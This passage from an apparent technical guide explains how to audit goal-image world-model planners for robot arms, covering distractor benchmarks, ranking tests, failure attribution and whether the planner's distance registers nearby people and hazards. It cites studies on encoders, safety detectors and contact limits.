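|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (moving a ball through a maze) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall (moving between two rooms) | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.58 | 0.53 |

In PointMaze, the distance looks almost perfect when tested on pictures alone, so that test would have missed nearly all of the planner's ranking errors. In Push-T, better predictions would hardly help, because the distance itself ranks the outcomes badly. The two cases need different fixes, and only the double scoring shows which one is needed.

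Prediction errors can also help by luck. You et al. gave LeWorldModel perfect predictions in TwoRoom while keeping the squared distance, and success fell by 5 to 8 points. At the shortest range, the ordinary world model had solved 11 of the 16 cases that failed with perfect predictions. In all 11, the agent stopped beside the doorway, where the true distance rises before it falls. They suggest that the ordinary model's errors had led it to underestimate the distance after moving forward. A new world model with better predictions could therefore perform worse with the same distance, so the ranking test needs to be repeated after any update to the model.

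A scene change can affect the world model's prediction error as well as the picture. Suppose the encoder registers a hand under the gripper, but the world model was trained only on empty tables. Its predictions might omit the hand after a step or two, and the planner would then score futures in which the table is clear. The encoder would pass the matched-photograph test, but the robot would still carry on. To check for this, the auditor runs the world model with the same actions from the pictures with and without the hand, and measures how far apart the two predictions remain at the step the planner scores.

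### What a success rate leaves out

A planner can succeed often even when the distance ranks its final candidates poorly, so counting successes can't replace the ranking test. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze experiments, the planner succeeded in about 90% of episodes with both a small and a large search when it replanned after every action. With the small search and no replanning, at least one final candidate reached the goal in 90% of episodes, but the top-scored one did so in only 56%. With the large search, the distance guided the planner to a good group of plans but didn't help it choose between them, since the top-scored candidate succeeded in 76% of episodes and a random final candidate in 77%.

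Replanning is a legitimate part of the system and lets a robot recover from many bad choices, but it can't undo a gripper closing on a hand. For scene changes that involve people, the first action matters more than the eventual success rate, and the auditor should report that action separately.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee success either, so an audit needs both the ranking and the success rate. Zhang and Li trained two new scoring networks that ranked fixed candidates better than the original distance did, but neither raised the success rate. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, two variants of LeWorldModel had nearly the same rank correlation with real outcomes in block-pushing (0.42 and 0.41) but succeeded 64% and 93% of the time. Each was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the gap.

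Carrying out every candidate from the same state requires a simulator, because nobody can reset a real table exactly 300 times. On a real robot, recordings can partly substitute for one. The auditor takes a moment from a successful recording, mixes the actions that followed with random alternatives, and checks whether the planner's distance ranks the recorded actions near the top. Alrasheed and colleagues did this with 2,958 recordings from a real robot arm. V-JEPA 2-AC tended to rank the recorded actions above the alternatives when the target was one step ahead, but did little better than chance at ten steps. The recordings differed from its training data, so it might do better on the robot it was trained on. For the mug robot, the auditor can repeat the test with a dimmed lamp edited into each starting picture and check whether the recorded actions rank lower.

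## Distractor and scene-variation benchmarks, and how to read their scores

The ranking test needs access to the planner's scores, which a buyer may not have. Most published robustness results come from a simpler test in which researchers change something in a simulated scene, let the agent attempt the task, and count how often it succeeds. That success rate depends on the encoder, the world model and the search, as well as on details of the test that are easy to miss, such as whether the goal image also shows the change.

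### Early benchmarks

The Distracting Control Suite (2021) added video backgrounds, colour changes and camera movement to a standard set of simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark (2021) used random colours and video backgrounds on similar tasks. DMC-VB (2024) added recordings with still and moving distractors, for agents that learn from stored data. *stable-worldmodel* notes that these benchmarks change only how a scene looks and work only with particular families of tasks.

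Benchmarks for robot arms cover more of the changes that happen on a table. KitchenShift (2021) changes the lighting, the camera and the look and layout of objects in a simulated kitchen. The Colosseum (2024) has 20 manipulation tasks and 14 kinds of change, including object colour and size, table texture, lighting, distractors and camera position.

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 pretrained encoders under changes in lighting and texture and with added distractor objects. Encoders designed for manipulation were not reliably robust to these changes. Among vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the network separated objects from their background without being trained to do so, which predicted it better than ImageNet accuracy did. This fits Terver and colleagues' explanation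 for DINO's advantage in planning, but the robots in the 2023 study imitated demonstrations and did not use a distance to a goal image.

### Changing one factor at a time

*stable-worldmodel* (May 2026) lets users change geometry and physics as well as appearance, and it tests planners that do use a goal distance. The main test is Push-T, the task from earlier sections in which a small disc (the agent) pushes a T-shaped block into the pose shown in a goal image. The platform's documentation lists 17 adjustable factors for this task, including the colour, size and shape of the disc and the block, the background colour, and the position of the anchor, a pale green T drawn on the canvas as a landmark.

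The user can fix a factor's value, such as a red background, or let the simulator choose it at random. Either way, the value stays the same for the whole episode, so flicker between frames can't cause a failure.

For programs with closed internals, such as Atari games, the platform edits the finished picture instead. Its eleven filters include ones that blur the picture, shift it, change its colours or cover parts of it. The colour filter roughly imitates a dimmed lamp, and the shift a bumped camera, though a real bump also changes the perspective. In one test, opaque squares covered parts of the Push-T picture. Success fell only slightly with a few squares, then quickly as their number grew. A square can hide the block, so part of this drop comes from missing information rather than distraction.

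### The Push-T scores

The table gives success rates in percent for three world models. PLDM, like the related LeWorldModel, learns its encoder from recordings of the task and represents each image as one vector.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Canvas colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
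| Anchor colour | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Anchor position | 32.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Block size | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Anchor size | 26.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Agent shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The colour rows are the clearest evidence of a fault, because the right action in this task doesn't depend on colour. LeWorldModel's score fell from 50.8% to 6.0% when the canvas changed colour and to 12.0% when the disc changed colour. Green backgrounds lowered the score much less than most other colours, perhaps because the training images already contained a green anchor.

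The shape rows are harder to interpret. A block of another shape moves differently when the disc pushes it, so an expert would push it differently. The world model wasn't trained on the motion of such blocks, so a low score could come from bad predictions even if the encoder registered the new shape perfectly.

Drops in percentage points are hard to compare when models start from different scores. Under a new canvas colour, LeWorldModel lost 45 points and DINO-WM lost 10, but DINO-WM started at only 20%, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is sturdier. The changed-scene scores are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 episodes each. If so, DINO-WM's fall from 20% to 10% is a difference of five episodes and could easily be chance, while LeWorldModel's fall is far too large to be chance.

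### Why the starting scores are so low

In the same paper's standard test, LeWorldModel solved 94% of Push-T episodes and DINO-WM solved 92%. That test took its starts and goals from expert recordings, like the models' training data. The tests in the table above used recordings of an agent that acted at random, which leaves the disc and block in arrangements that an expert rarely produces. Those episodes therefore differed from the training data even before any colour changed.

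An earlier paper on the same platform, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It reported that DINO-WM's success rate dropped from 94.0% on expert recordings to 12.0% on random ones with no visual change. Its February robustness table nevertheless gave 94.0% as the score for an unchanged scene, while the scores for changed scenes were the same as DINO-WM's in the May table. Recolouring the block therefore appears to cut success from 94% to 18% in the February table, but from 20% to 18% in the May table.

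Even the May baseline may not be a perfect match, because the unchanged and changed scenes may have had different starts and goals. A score of 50.8% can't come from 50 episodes, but it could come from 130 successes in 256, and the paper used 256 episodes per setting in a related analysis.

The scores for larger blocks and anchors may not measure the effect of size. In stable-worldmodel's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.envs.pusht*, an older version of the task, the function that builds the T-shaped block replaces the requested size with a fixed one, and the drawing routine ignores the anchor's size setting. Asking for a larger block or anchor would not have changed the picture. If this version produced the table, LeWorldModel scored 20% and 26% on scenes that looked unchanged, and something other than the scene change caused the drop from 50.8%. The effect of a new canvas colour would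 then be much smaller than 45 points, though 6% would still be a poor score.

An auditor can catch both problems with a sham change. The platform allows fixed values, so the auditor can "change" the canvas to its usual white and run the full test. Success should match the baseline. Saving and looking at a few pictures from every condition also helps.

In live tests, where the simulator generates a new start and goal for each episode, the same code varies the starting positions and the block's angle by default. Naming any other factor replaces that default list, so a test that names only the background colour would start every episode from the same arrangement. To avoid this, the auditor should name the starting positions along with the colour.

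### Does the goal image show the change?

Because a displacement shared by both embeddings cancels out, a score means something different when the goal image shows the change too.

In live tests, stable-worldmodel's Push-T code chooses the colours first, moves the disc and block to their goal positions, draws the goal image, and then moves everything back to the start. A red canvas is therefore red in both the goal image and the starting image.

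Tests based on recordings take the start from one frame and the goal from a later frame of the same recording, 25 steps later in the Push-T experiments. If the canvas was red during the recording, it is red in both. But *stable-worldmodel* also lets users apply factors when they replay a recording, and a plain recording could then supply a white goal for a red scene. The paper's broadest test used new episodes recorded with the changes switched on, so the goals used for the scores in the table probably match their scenes too.

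If the colours in the goal image and the current view do match, LeWorldModel's 6% points to a more serious problem than a simple shift in every embedding, which would have cancelled. The new colour may have distorted the distances between block positions, or the world model may have made bad predictions from colours it had never seen. The score also wouldn't cover a change that appears only in the current view, such as a lamp that dims after the user has taken the goal photograph. To test that case, the auditor can draw the goal image with the usual colours and then run the episode with the new ones.

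### Backgrounds and moving dots

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM against an encoder they had designed to ignore backgrounds. They changed the background in four ways and, in a separate test, added coloured dots that moved without touching anything. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal position in a maze, DINO-WM lost 10% to 40% of its successes when the background changed but only 2.5% when the dots were added.

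These percentages are relative to each model's own score in the unchanged scene. Each condition had 50 episodes, so the percentages are easy to convert back into counts. The Push-T models in the table were trained on only 1,000 samples.

| Successes out of 50 | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, new encoder | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
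| Slight colour change | 36 | 40 | 19 | 18 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 38 | 19 | 18 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 39 | 12 | 16 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 6 | 15 |

The 2.5% loss was a single episode. On Push-T, the moving distractors eliminated 18 of DINO-WM's 24 successes, more than any background did. The two experiments differed in task and training data, so we can't tell from them why the results differed, but they do show that planners don't always perform better with moving distractors than with new backgrounds.

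In the unchanged Push-T scene, the new encoder succeeded 18 times and DINO-WM 24, a difference that the relative losses don't show. The difference could be chance, but a workshop with fixed lighting and a plain table might have no reason to switch to the new encoder.

Varying the training images also helped. When Toso and colleagues gave 40% of DINO-WM's maze recordings random backgrounds, its performance didn't drop under the two milder changes, but it still dropped 22% under the large gradient, which was outside the training range.

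### How an encoder learns to ignore too much

The new encoder shrinks each DINOv2 patch vector from 384 numbers to 32. Its training compares pairs of scenes and minimises

$$\big(\|w - w'\| - \gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|\big)^2$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the new embeddings of two scenes, $a$ and $a'$ are the actions that followed in the recordings, $T$ is the world model, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula makes the embeddings of two scenes more similar if the world model predicts similar next scenes for them. This is called bisimulation. A floor's checkered pattern doesn't affect how a ball rolls, so the encoder can leave the pattern out of the embedding.

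But many required changes don't affect movement either. A blue mug slides across a table just as a red one does, so an encoder trained this way might lose the colour, even if the user asked for the blue mug. The usual definition of bisimulation has a second term that separates scenes with different rewards. Toso and colleagues left it out because they wanted one encoder for many tasks, and their recordings needed no reward labels. That suits their purpose, but it leaves nothing in the formula to preserve a feature that matters only to the user.

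That encoder would mostly score well on these benchmarks, since nearly all of their scene changes are nuisances. The loss shows up only in trials where the change matters, including trials with a person in the scene, whom a benchmark would count as a distractor.

### Adding trials where the change matters

To test a feature the goal requires, the auditor can use two goal images of the same scene that differ only in that feature, such as whether the mug is on the left or right of the tray. The robot tries to reach each goal from the same start, and the pair passes only if both attempts succeed. If the encoder gives both images the same embedding, the planner chooses the same actions for both, given the same random draws. It can then reach at most one of the goals, so it fails every such pair. A planner that reaches each goal 80% of the time, independently, would pass 64% of the pairs.

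The two goals must be far enough apart that no single outcome satisfies both. Push-T accepts a block angle within 20° of the goal, so goals 90° apart would work, but an angle midway between goals 30° apart would satisfy both.

Some required changes call for a different action rather than a different destination. If another object is in the mug's place on the tray, the arm must move that object or put the mug elsewhere. The auditor has to write a new success rule for these trials, because the usual rules check only where things end up. The stable-worldmodel documentation describes a Push-T episode as successful when the block is within 20 pixels and 20° of its goal. The older code measures the disc's position together with the block's, so an episode can fail even when the block is in the right place. Neither rule checks whether the robot knocked over a glass on the way.

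The scores for the two kinds of trial should stay separate. Here is an invented audit with ten nuisance changes and one required change:

| | Average success, ten nuisance changes | Success, one required change | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Encoder B | 75% | 70% | 75% |

Encoder A has the best overall average even though it almost always fails when the change matters. A high score on the changes that matter isn't enough either, because a robot that never moved would get one if those changes required stopping, yet it would fail when the change didn't matter.

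### Finding the faulty part

If the mug robot succeeds less often with a red cloth on the table, the encoder may have represented the red scenes badly, the world model may have predicted badly from them, or the search may have missed a good plan. Reka's *WorldModelGym* notes that task success mixes the world model's accuracy with the planner's ability to exploit its errors. A search that tries thousands of candidate plans tends to find ones whose predicted outcomes are better than the real outcomes would be.

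Average prediction error doesn't separate these causes. *stable-worldmodel* compared it in successful and failed Push-T episodes, with 256 episodes for each of four kinds of recording. Errors grew as scenes became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed episodes largely overlapped in every setting.

A better method is to replace one part at a time with the truth, which a simulator can supply. First, the auditor runs the ordinary system. Next, the simulator carries out every candidate and draws the resulting picture, red cloth included, and the encoder turns that picture into an embedding. This removes the world model's errors but keeps the goal distance. Finally, the auditor replaces the goal distance with the mug's actual distance from its place, so that only the search and its planning range can fail. All three runs need the same starts and goals, with and without the cloth.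 With invented results:

| Source of the outcomes | Distance | No cloth | Red cloth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Embeddings | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Simulator | Embeddings | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Simulator | True positions | 95% | 95% | None |

Replacing the world model recovers 35 of the 50 points lost, so most of the loss comes from bad predictions about red scenes. Replacing the embeddings with true positions recovers the other 15, which suggests that the encoder and the distance formula are responsible for them. A better encoder would therefore fix only the smaller problem. The search fails in 5% of cases with or without the cloth.

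The shares are only a guide because faults can interact. You et al. found in TwoRoom that perfect predictions can lower success when the goal distance is misleading. If the simulator run does worse than the ordinary run, the world model's errors have probably been hiding a fault in the distance.

A fourth run helps when a change may affect more than appearance. The auditor keeps the changed scene in the simulator but gives the encoder pictures of the same arrangement without the change. For the red cloth, the pictures show the mug and arm in their actual positions on a bare table. If success returns to 80%, the cloth's appearance caused the loss. Otherwise, the cloth may also have changed how the mug slides.

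The planner in stable-worldmodel makes these swaps fairly easy because it accepts any object that returns a cost for each candidate. The auditor can write one that calls the simulator and leave the search unchanged. Calling the simulator takes more computation, though. With the paper's Push-T settings of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and 25 steps per candidate, a single plan takes 225,000 simulated steps. A smaller search needs fewer steps, but the auditor then has to use it in all the runs.

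To test a real robot, the auditor needs a simulated copy of the table. Before trusting the copy, the auditor should lay the red cloth on both tables and run the ordinary system on each. If the real robot loses 50 points and the simulated one loses 10, the copy is missing whatever caused most of the loss.

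## People in the scene: presence, pose and safety

People are the hardest part of a scene to test, because the right response can depend on a few centimetres. A colleague reading at the next bench is a nuisance change, but the same colleague reaching for the mug is a required one. No published study seems to have measured whether a goal distance reflects a person's safety. The closest evidence comes from image encoders, robots that imitate demonstrations, and separate safety checks, so an auditor has to measure this directly on the robot being tested.

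### Four questions and four pairs

"Does the robot notice people?" is too vague to test, because the goal distance might change when a person appears but not when they fall over, or when a hand arrives but not when it moves from a safe place to a dangerous one. For each narrower question, the table lists a matched pair that puts nobody at risk and a comparison pair with a similar change but no person.

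| Does the distance register... | Matched pair | Comparison pair |
|---|---|---|
| that someone is there? | The table with and without a rubber hand under the gripper | The table with and without a rolled cloth of the same size |
| their posture? | A simulated person standing, then lying in the same spot | A simulated coat stand upright, then lying down |
| their nearness to a hazard? | A rubber hand 30 cm from the gripper, then 2 cm from it | A cup moved the same way |
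| whether they are hurt? | A photograph of a mannequin with a painted wound, then the same photograph with the wound edited out | The same red patch on the floor, then edited out |

If the cloth raises the distance as much as the hand does, the distance probably reflects the presence of an object of that size, not of a person in particular. That may be enough for a robot that should stop for anything under its gripper, but not for one that should push cloths aside and wait for hands.

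The stand-in has to look like a person to the encoder. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) lists dummies, made from cylinders covered in denim or soft cotton, for robot safety tests. The one for a squatting person is 50 cm tall and 30 cm across. A cylinder may suit a laser scanner, which measures shape, but an encoder trained on photographs may encode it as furniture. The auditor can check a mannequin by switching off the arm's power, photographing a volunteer in the same position, and comparing the displacements that the mannequin and the volunteer produce.

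A single picture often can't show whether someone is hurt. A person asleep on the floor can look exactly like someone unconscious. The wound pair therefore tests only one visible sign of injury. Requiring a response to anyone lying on the floor is safer, so posture is the more useful test.

### Small edits that matter a lot

Edited pictures are a convenient source of pairs, but they need a lot of checking. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYPAIRS*, made 1,510 pairs of nearly identical images, only one of which breaks a written safety policy. They always edited from unsafe to safe because this gave more realistic results. An unsafe picture usually has one thing wrong, such as a weapon, while a safe picture can be made unsafe in many ways.

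For each unsafe picture, the language model GPT-4o wrote an editing instruction, using a caption and an existing explanation of what was wrong. An image editor then made four versions. GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions on each one, covering the details that should have changed and those that should have stayed the same. Any wrong answer disqualified the edit. In one example, the check rejected an edit that had needlessly altered a flag.

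The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then inspected the rest and rejected 23% of them, so about 22 of every 100 edits passed both checks. At that rate, an auditor who wants 60 edited pairs of a hand under the gripper would need to attempt nearly 280 edits.

Eight vision-language models then judged the pictures one at a time against the written policy. All eight were less accurate on these pictures than on the collection that supplied the unsafe ones, by up to 5 percentage points. Their most common mistake was calling both pictures in a pair safe. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

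Helbling and colleagues traced some of the errors to the image encoder. Using the CLIP encoder from LLaVA 1.5, one of the models, they measured the cosine similarity within each pair. On average, it was higher than the similarity between pictures in the original collection and their closest matches with the opposite label. LLaVA 1.5 also made more errors on pairs with higher similarity. This is only a correlation, since a subtle edit may move the embedding less and also be harder to judge for other reasons. GPT-4o's results suggest that the encoder isn't the only problem. It answered concrete questions about the edits fairly reliably but judged only 63% of the pictures correctly, so a model can apparently notice a detail without treating it as dangerous.

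The pairs cover content-safety categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. They don't test people near robots, and a picture of a hand under a gripper would probably break none of these policies. An auditor can reuse the editing method but can't infer anything about a goal distance from the error rates.

An older method finds difficult pairs without editing anything. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large photo collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP embeddings but below 0.6 in DINOv2 embeddings. The differences that CLIP had largely missed fell into nine groups. They included the direction something faces, its state, and its position relative to other things, which all matter for a person near a robot. Larger CLIP models with more training data did clearly better on only two of the nine groups, colour and state.

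"Blind" is a slight exaggeration, since embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 can still be nearly a third of their length apart. The search also used DINOv2 as its reference, so it could not find changes that DINOv2 misses. For a planner built on DINOv2, the auditor can instead test DINOv2 against a simulator's records, by searching a large set of simulated scenes with people for pairs that DINOv2 places close together even though the person has moved or fallen.

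### Position and posture in embeddings

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, compared more than 350 vision networks with a much simpler description, the 3D positions of people's joints. They used each to predict how viewers had rated 250 three-second videos of two people. Joint positions predicted whether the people faced each other better than 99% of the networks did, and how far apart they were better than 74% did. Only the advantage for facing was statistically significant.

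Twelve numbers giving each person's 3D position and facing direction did nearly as well as all the joints. The same information without depth did much worse. When Qin and Isik added the twelve numbers to the networks' embeddings, the average correlation with the viewers' ratings rose by 0.29 for facing and by 0.08 for distance. Many embeddings evidently don't encode people's depth and facing direction in an easily readable form. The study used linear readouts, so the embeddings may still hold some of this information in another form.

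In one camera's view, a hand directly below the gripper and a hand 20 cm behind it can cover almost the same patches, so the auditor should include pairs in which the rubber hand moves towards or away from the camera, as well as sideways.

Encoders trained to recognise individual people may be a poor choice for detecting posture. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025) estimated how much information three such encoders held about a person's angle to the camera. In all three, information about the sideways angle was weaker in the last layer than in earlier ones, and in one, SemReID, it fell close to zero. This makes sense because the encoders have to recognise someone from any side. "Pose" in this study means the viewing angle, so the results don't show whether these encoders can tell standing from lying down.

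### How a lamp can outweigh a hand

Even if the encoder registers a hand clearly, the hand may add little to the goal distance. The cost used by Mylonas and Spyropoulos averages over every patch, and a hand covers only a few. Take a 14 × 14 grid, which has 196 patches. Suppose a hand shifts every number in 4 patches by 1.0, and a slightly dimmer lamp shifts every number in all 196 patches by 0.05. The average absolute differences are

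$$\text{hand: } \frac{4 \times 1.0}{196} \approx 0.02 \qquad\qquad \text{lamp: } \frac{196 \times 0.05}{196} = 0.05$$

The lamp counts about two and a half times as much as the hand, even though it shifts each patch only a twentieth as far. Squaring the differences makes the hand count eight times as much as the lamp. The lamp then counts more only if it shifts every patch by more than about 0.14, or about 0.07 when compared with a fingertip that covers one patch.

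Cropping the picture increases the hand's effect on the distance. If the auditor keeps only the quarter of the picture around the tray and enlarges it to full size, the hand covers 16 of 196 patches and adds 0.08 to the average absolute difference, more than the lamp's 0.05. But the cropped picture may no longer show a person walking up to the table. Using a finer grid on the uncropped picture doesn't help, because the hand's share of the patches stays the same. With 28 × 28 patches, the hand would cover 16 of 784.

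A separate alarm could use the largest patch difference instead of the average. In this example, that difference would be 1.0 for the hand and 0.05 for the lamp. The alarm would also react to a pen, so it would need some way to tell a pen from a hand.

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, found that removing the spatial layout by averaging also made a trained hazard detector for robot arms less accurate. The detector keeps a coarse grid of features for each camera view. When they pooled each view into a single vector and retrained the detector, its balanced accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe actions allowed.

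### When the goal image shows an empty table

A user will normally photograph the goal with nobody near the table, so a person who appears later usually raises the distance by making part of the scene differ from the goal image. The higher distance doesn't make the arm stop, even though it looks like the response an auditor wants. A hand that stays visible in every predicted outcome has little effect on the planner's choice, like the dimmed lamp in the ranking example.

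The planner may even select a candidate that hides the hand. Suppose the camera looks down on the table and two candidates leave the mug equally far from the tray, but one puts the gripper between the camera and the hand. The goal image shows bare table in both places where the gripper might end up. In this invented example, the gripper adds 0.8 to the distance for each of the 4 patches it covers, and a visible hand adds 1.0 for each of its 4 patches.

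| Where the gripper ends | Cost of the gripper | Cost of the hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over bare table | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Over the hand, hiding it | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The planner would hold the gripper over the person's hand, because that makes the picture look more like an empty table. With real patch vectors, the effect may be weaker or absent. To test for it, the auditor can put a rubber hand on the table, score a fixed list of candidates, and check whether those ending above the hand move up the ranking.

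The goal distance also does not measure contact along the way. The planners described by Mylonas and Spyropoulos and by Hara and Suzuki score only the last predicted embedding. An arm that sweeps through someone's hand and then reaches the right position gets the same score as one that goes around the hand, if the world model predicts the same final scene. This is less of a problem for a planner that looks only one short action ahead, but it can still end its action too close to the hand.

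Adding a person to the goal image would create a different problem, because the distance would then tend to rise when that person left. A person who has fallen beside the table is a harder case. The arm can't help them up, and the planner can't call for help because its only options are gripper movements. It would keep working on the mug even if the fall doubled every candidate's goal distance.

### When ignoring a person is the right result

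Su, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, let a person move freely in view of two robot arms, one rigid and one soft, while the arms did their tasks. They report that this had "zero influence" as long as the person didn't cover or interrupt the workspace, but they give no figures for the test. The arms followed written instructions, so there was no distance to a goal image to measure. The researchers also cropped the camera images, so some of the person's movements may never have reached the model.

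A person who stays out of reach should have no influence. An expert would carry on with the same action, and a robot that stopped for every passer-by would be useless in a shared workshop. A lack of influence becomes dangerous when the person's position should change what the arm does, for example when someone leans over the tray. A report of "no influence" could describe either case unless it also gives the distance between the person and the arm.

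Another test by Su and colleagues raises the same problem. In each trial, a person twice stopped the soft arm or pushed it away, for about five seconds each time, and the arm then returned to its path and finished the task. Returning is useful after an accidental bump, and the arm weighs only 5 kg and bends on contact. But if the person had pushed it away to protect someone, it should have stayed away.

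To separate the two cases, the auditor can first use the arm's reach and stopping distance to decide how close a hand may get before the arm must stop. The auditor then places a mannequin's hand 2 m from the gripper, then 1 m, 50 cm, 20 cm and directly underneath, and reruns the planner each time. The first action should stay the same while the hand is beyond the chosen distance and change to a stop once the hand is within it. An arm that never stops fails the test, and one that already stops at 2 m may be too cautious to use.

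Robots often can't learn this response from their training data. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *HABIT* that robot recordings usually contain no people, and they collected 164 hours in which a person shares the workspace. In an early version, the operators steering the robot paused when the person approached, and the trained robot still often collided with people. After the operators began pulling the arms back instead, the robot learned to avoid the person.

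Those robots copied the operators' actions, which a goal-image planner doesn't do. Recordings with people in them could teach the planner's world model how hands move, but pulling the arm back would still score badly whenever it increased the distance to the goal image.

### Using a separate check

Slow planning is one reason not to rely on the goal distance alone. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to choose an action, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time. Even a planner that always stopped for a hand in the photograph wouldn't detect one that arrived a second later.

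*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate check that runs while the robot moves. An AI agent writes a short program that detects people using a small vision-language model and a depth camera. When the program's condition is met, it stops the robot and wakes the agent, which can then rewrite the program. The tests used 168 simulated kitchen scenes with a moving person and counted any contact as a failure.

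| Check | Task success | Episodes without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks only between actions | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Agent writes a stop program and updates it | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| Agent writes one program and keeps it | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Robot holds still while the person is within 0.6 m | 16.1% | 86.0% |

The fixed 0.6 m rule was the safest, but the robot finished less than half as many tasks as with the updated program. It still touched the person in 14% of episodes, though in some of those the person may have walked into a stationary robot. The person was a scripted figure, and the simulation paused while the models computed, so the rates don't show how safe a real kitchen would be. On a real arm, with nothing paused, one check took 0.24 seconds on average. When a person blocked the arm or moved its target, the arm completed 25 of 40 trials with the updated program and 5 of 40 when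 the agent looked only between actions.

Before a movement starts, the detector built by Shan and colleagues assesses the risk from the current scene, the proposed actions and a predicted image of their outcome. If the risk is too high, it makes the arm retreat. The team trained it on about 25,000 short robot movements, labelled by what happened when the robot carried them out. Most of the hazards were collisions and dropped objects, but some involved a knife moving towards a person's hand.

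On 300 test questions, the detector's balanced accuracy was 94.2%. The best of ten general-purpose AI models, which had no special training for the test, reached 73.0%. On the knife questions, the general models responded to the knife but not to the position of the hand. They apparently detected a hazard but not how near it was, so presence and nearness need separate pairs. The trained detector's balanced accuracy fell to 75.9% on four tasks that were not in its training data.

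Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested general models on nearness more directly. They simulated people and robots sharing rooms, including near misses where the two came within 1.5 m without touching. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Gemini model for robotics had to classify short clips as safe, a collision with an object or a collision with a person, and in a second task to warn of a collision before it happened. The best score on either task was 56%, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms and is averaged over the three answers. A human expert reached 74%. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. A general model may still be useful as an extra observer, but these results don't support making it the only safeguard.

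### Sharing the planner's encoder

A supplier might build the person check on the planner's embedding, because the robot already computes it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that such a check can produce unsafe behaviour when the embedding lacks the feature that matters for safety.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, put a number on the cost of a poor embedding. They sort recorded movements into cells, each containing similar embeddings and similar actions. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe movements and $b_j$ hazardous ones, the overlap is

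$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

This is the share of safe movements that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. A check that makes one decision per cell must also block these safe movements if it is to block every recorded hazard. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 safe movements, and one encoder puts 300 of them in cells with a hazard while another puts 50 there. The check would have to refuse 30% of the safe movements with the first encoder and 5% with the second.

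A real check can use a trained classifier that makes finer distinctions within a cell. Mootz and colleagues score hazards held out of training, then choose a threshold so that the check accepts a new hazard with at most a chosen probability, such as 1%. This takes at least 99 held-out hazards for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out hazards, and it assumes that future hazards resemble the held-out ones.

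The guarantee holds even if the encoder doesn't register hands at all, but the robot is then useless. If hazards and safe movements get the same distribution of scores, a check that accepts only 1% of hazards also accepts only about 1% of safe movements. A low rate of missed hazards therefore means little unless the supplier also reports how often the robot stops when there is no hazard.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated task where a robot pushes a ball past a block, and the same push could be safe or hazardous depending on where the block stood. One design used the planner's embedding unchanged, another added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With all three held to the same limit on missed hazards, it also refused the fewest safe actions and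 let the planner reach the most goals. The task included no people, but the result is a good reason to ask whether a supplier's person check has its own encoder.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the robot a picture of a situation to avoid. For the mug robot, this could be a photograph of a rubber hand under the gripper, which would make the hand part of the robot's instructions. A goal image without a hand can't do that. But the method still measures similarity between embeddings, so the auditor would have to check that dimming the lamp doesn't hide a scene's resemblance to the photograph.

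### Limits that don't depend on recognising a person

Limiting a robot's contact energy reduces the harm it can do when other checks fail, such as when every encoder misses the hand. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks a factory robot's movements against limits that range from 0.49 joules for a hand to 1.60 joules for the torso. If the moving part of an arm had an effective mass of 5 kg, it would have to stay below about 0.44 metres per second to meet the limit for a hand. These limits don't prevent contact or help someone who has fallen.

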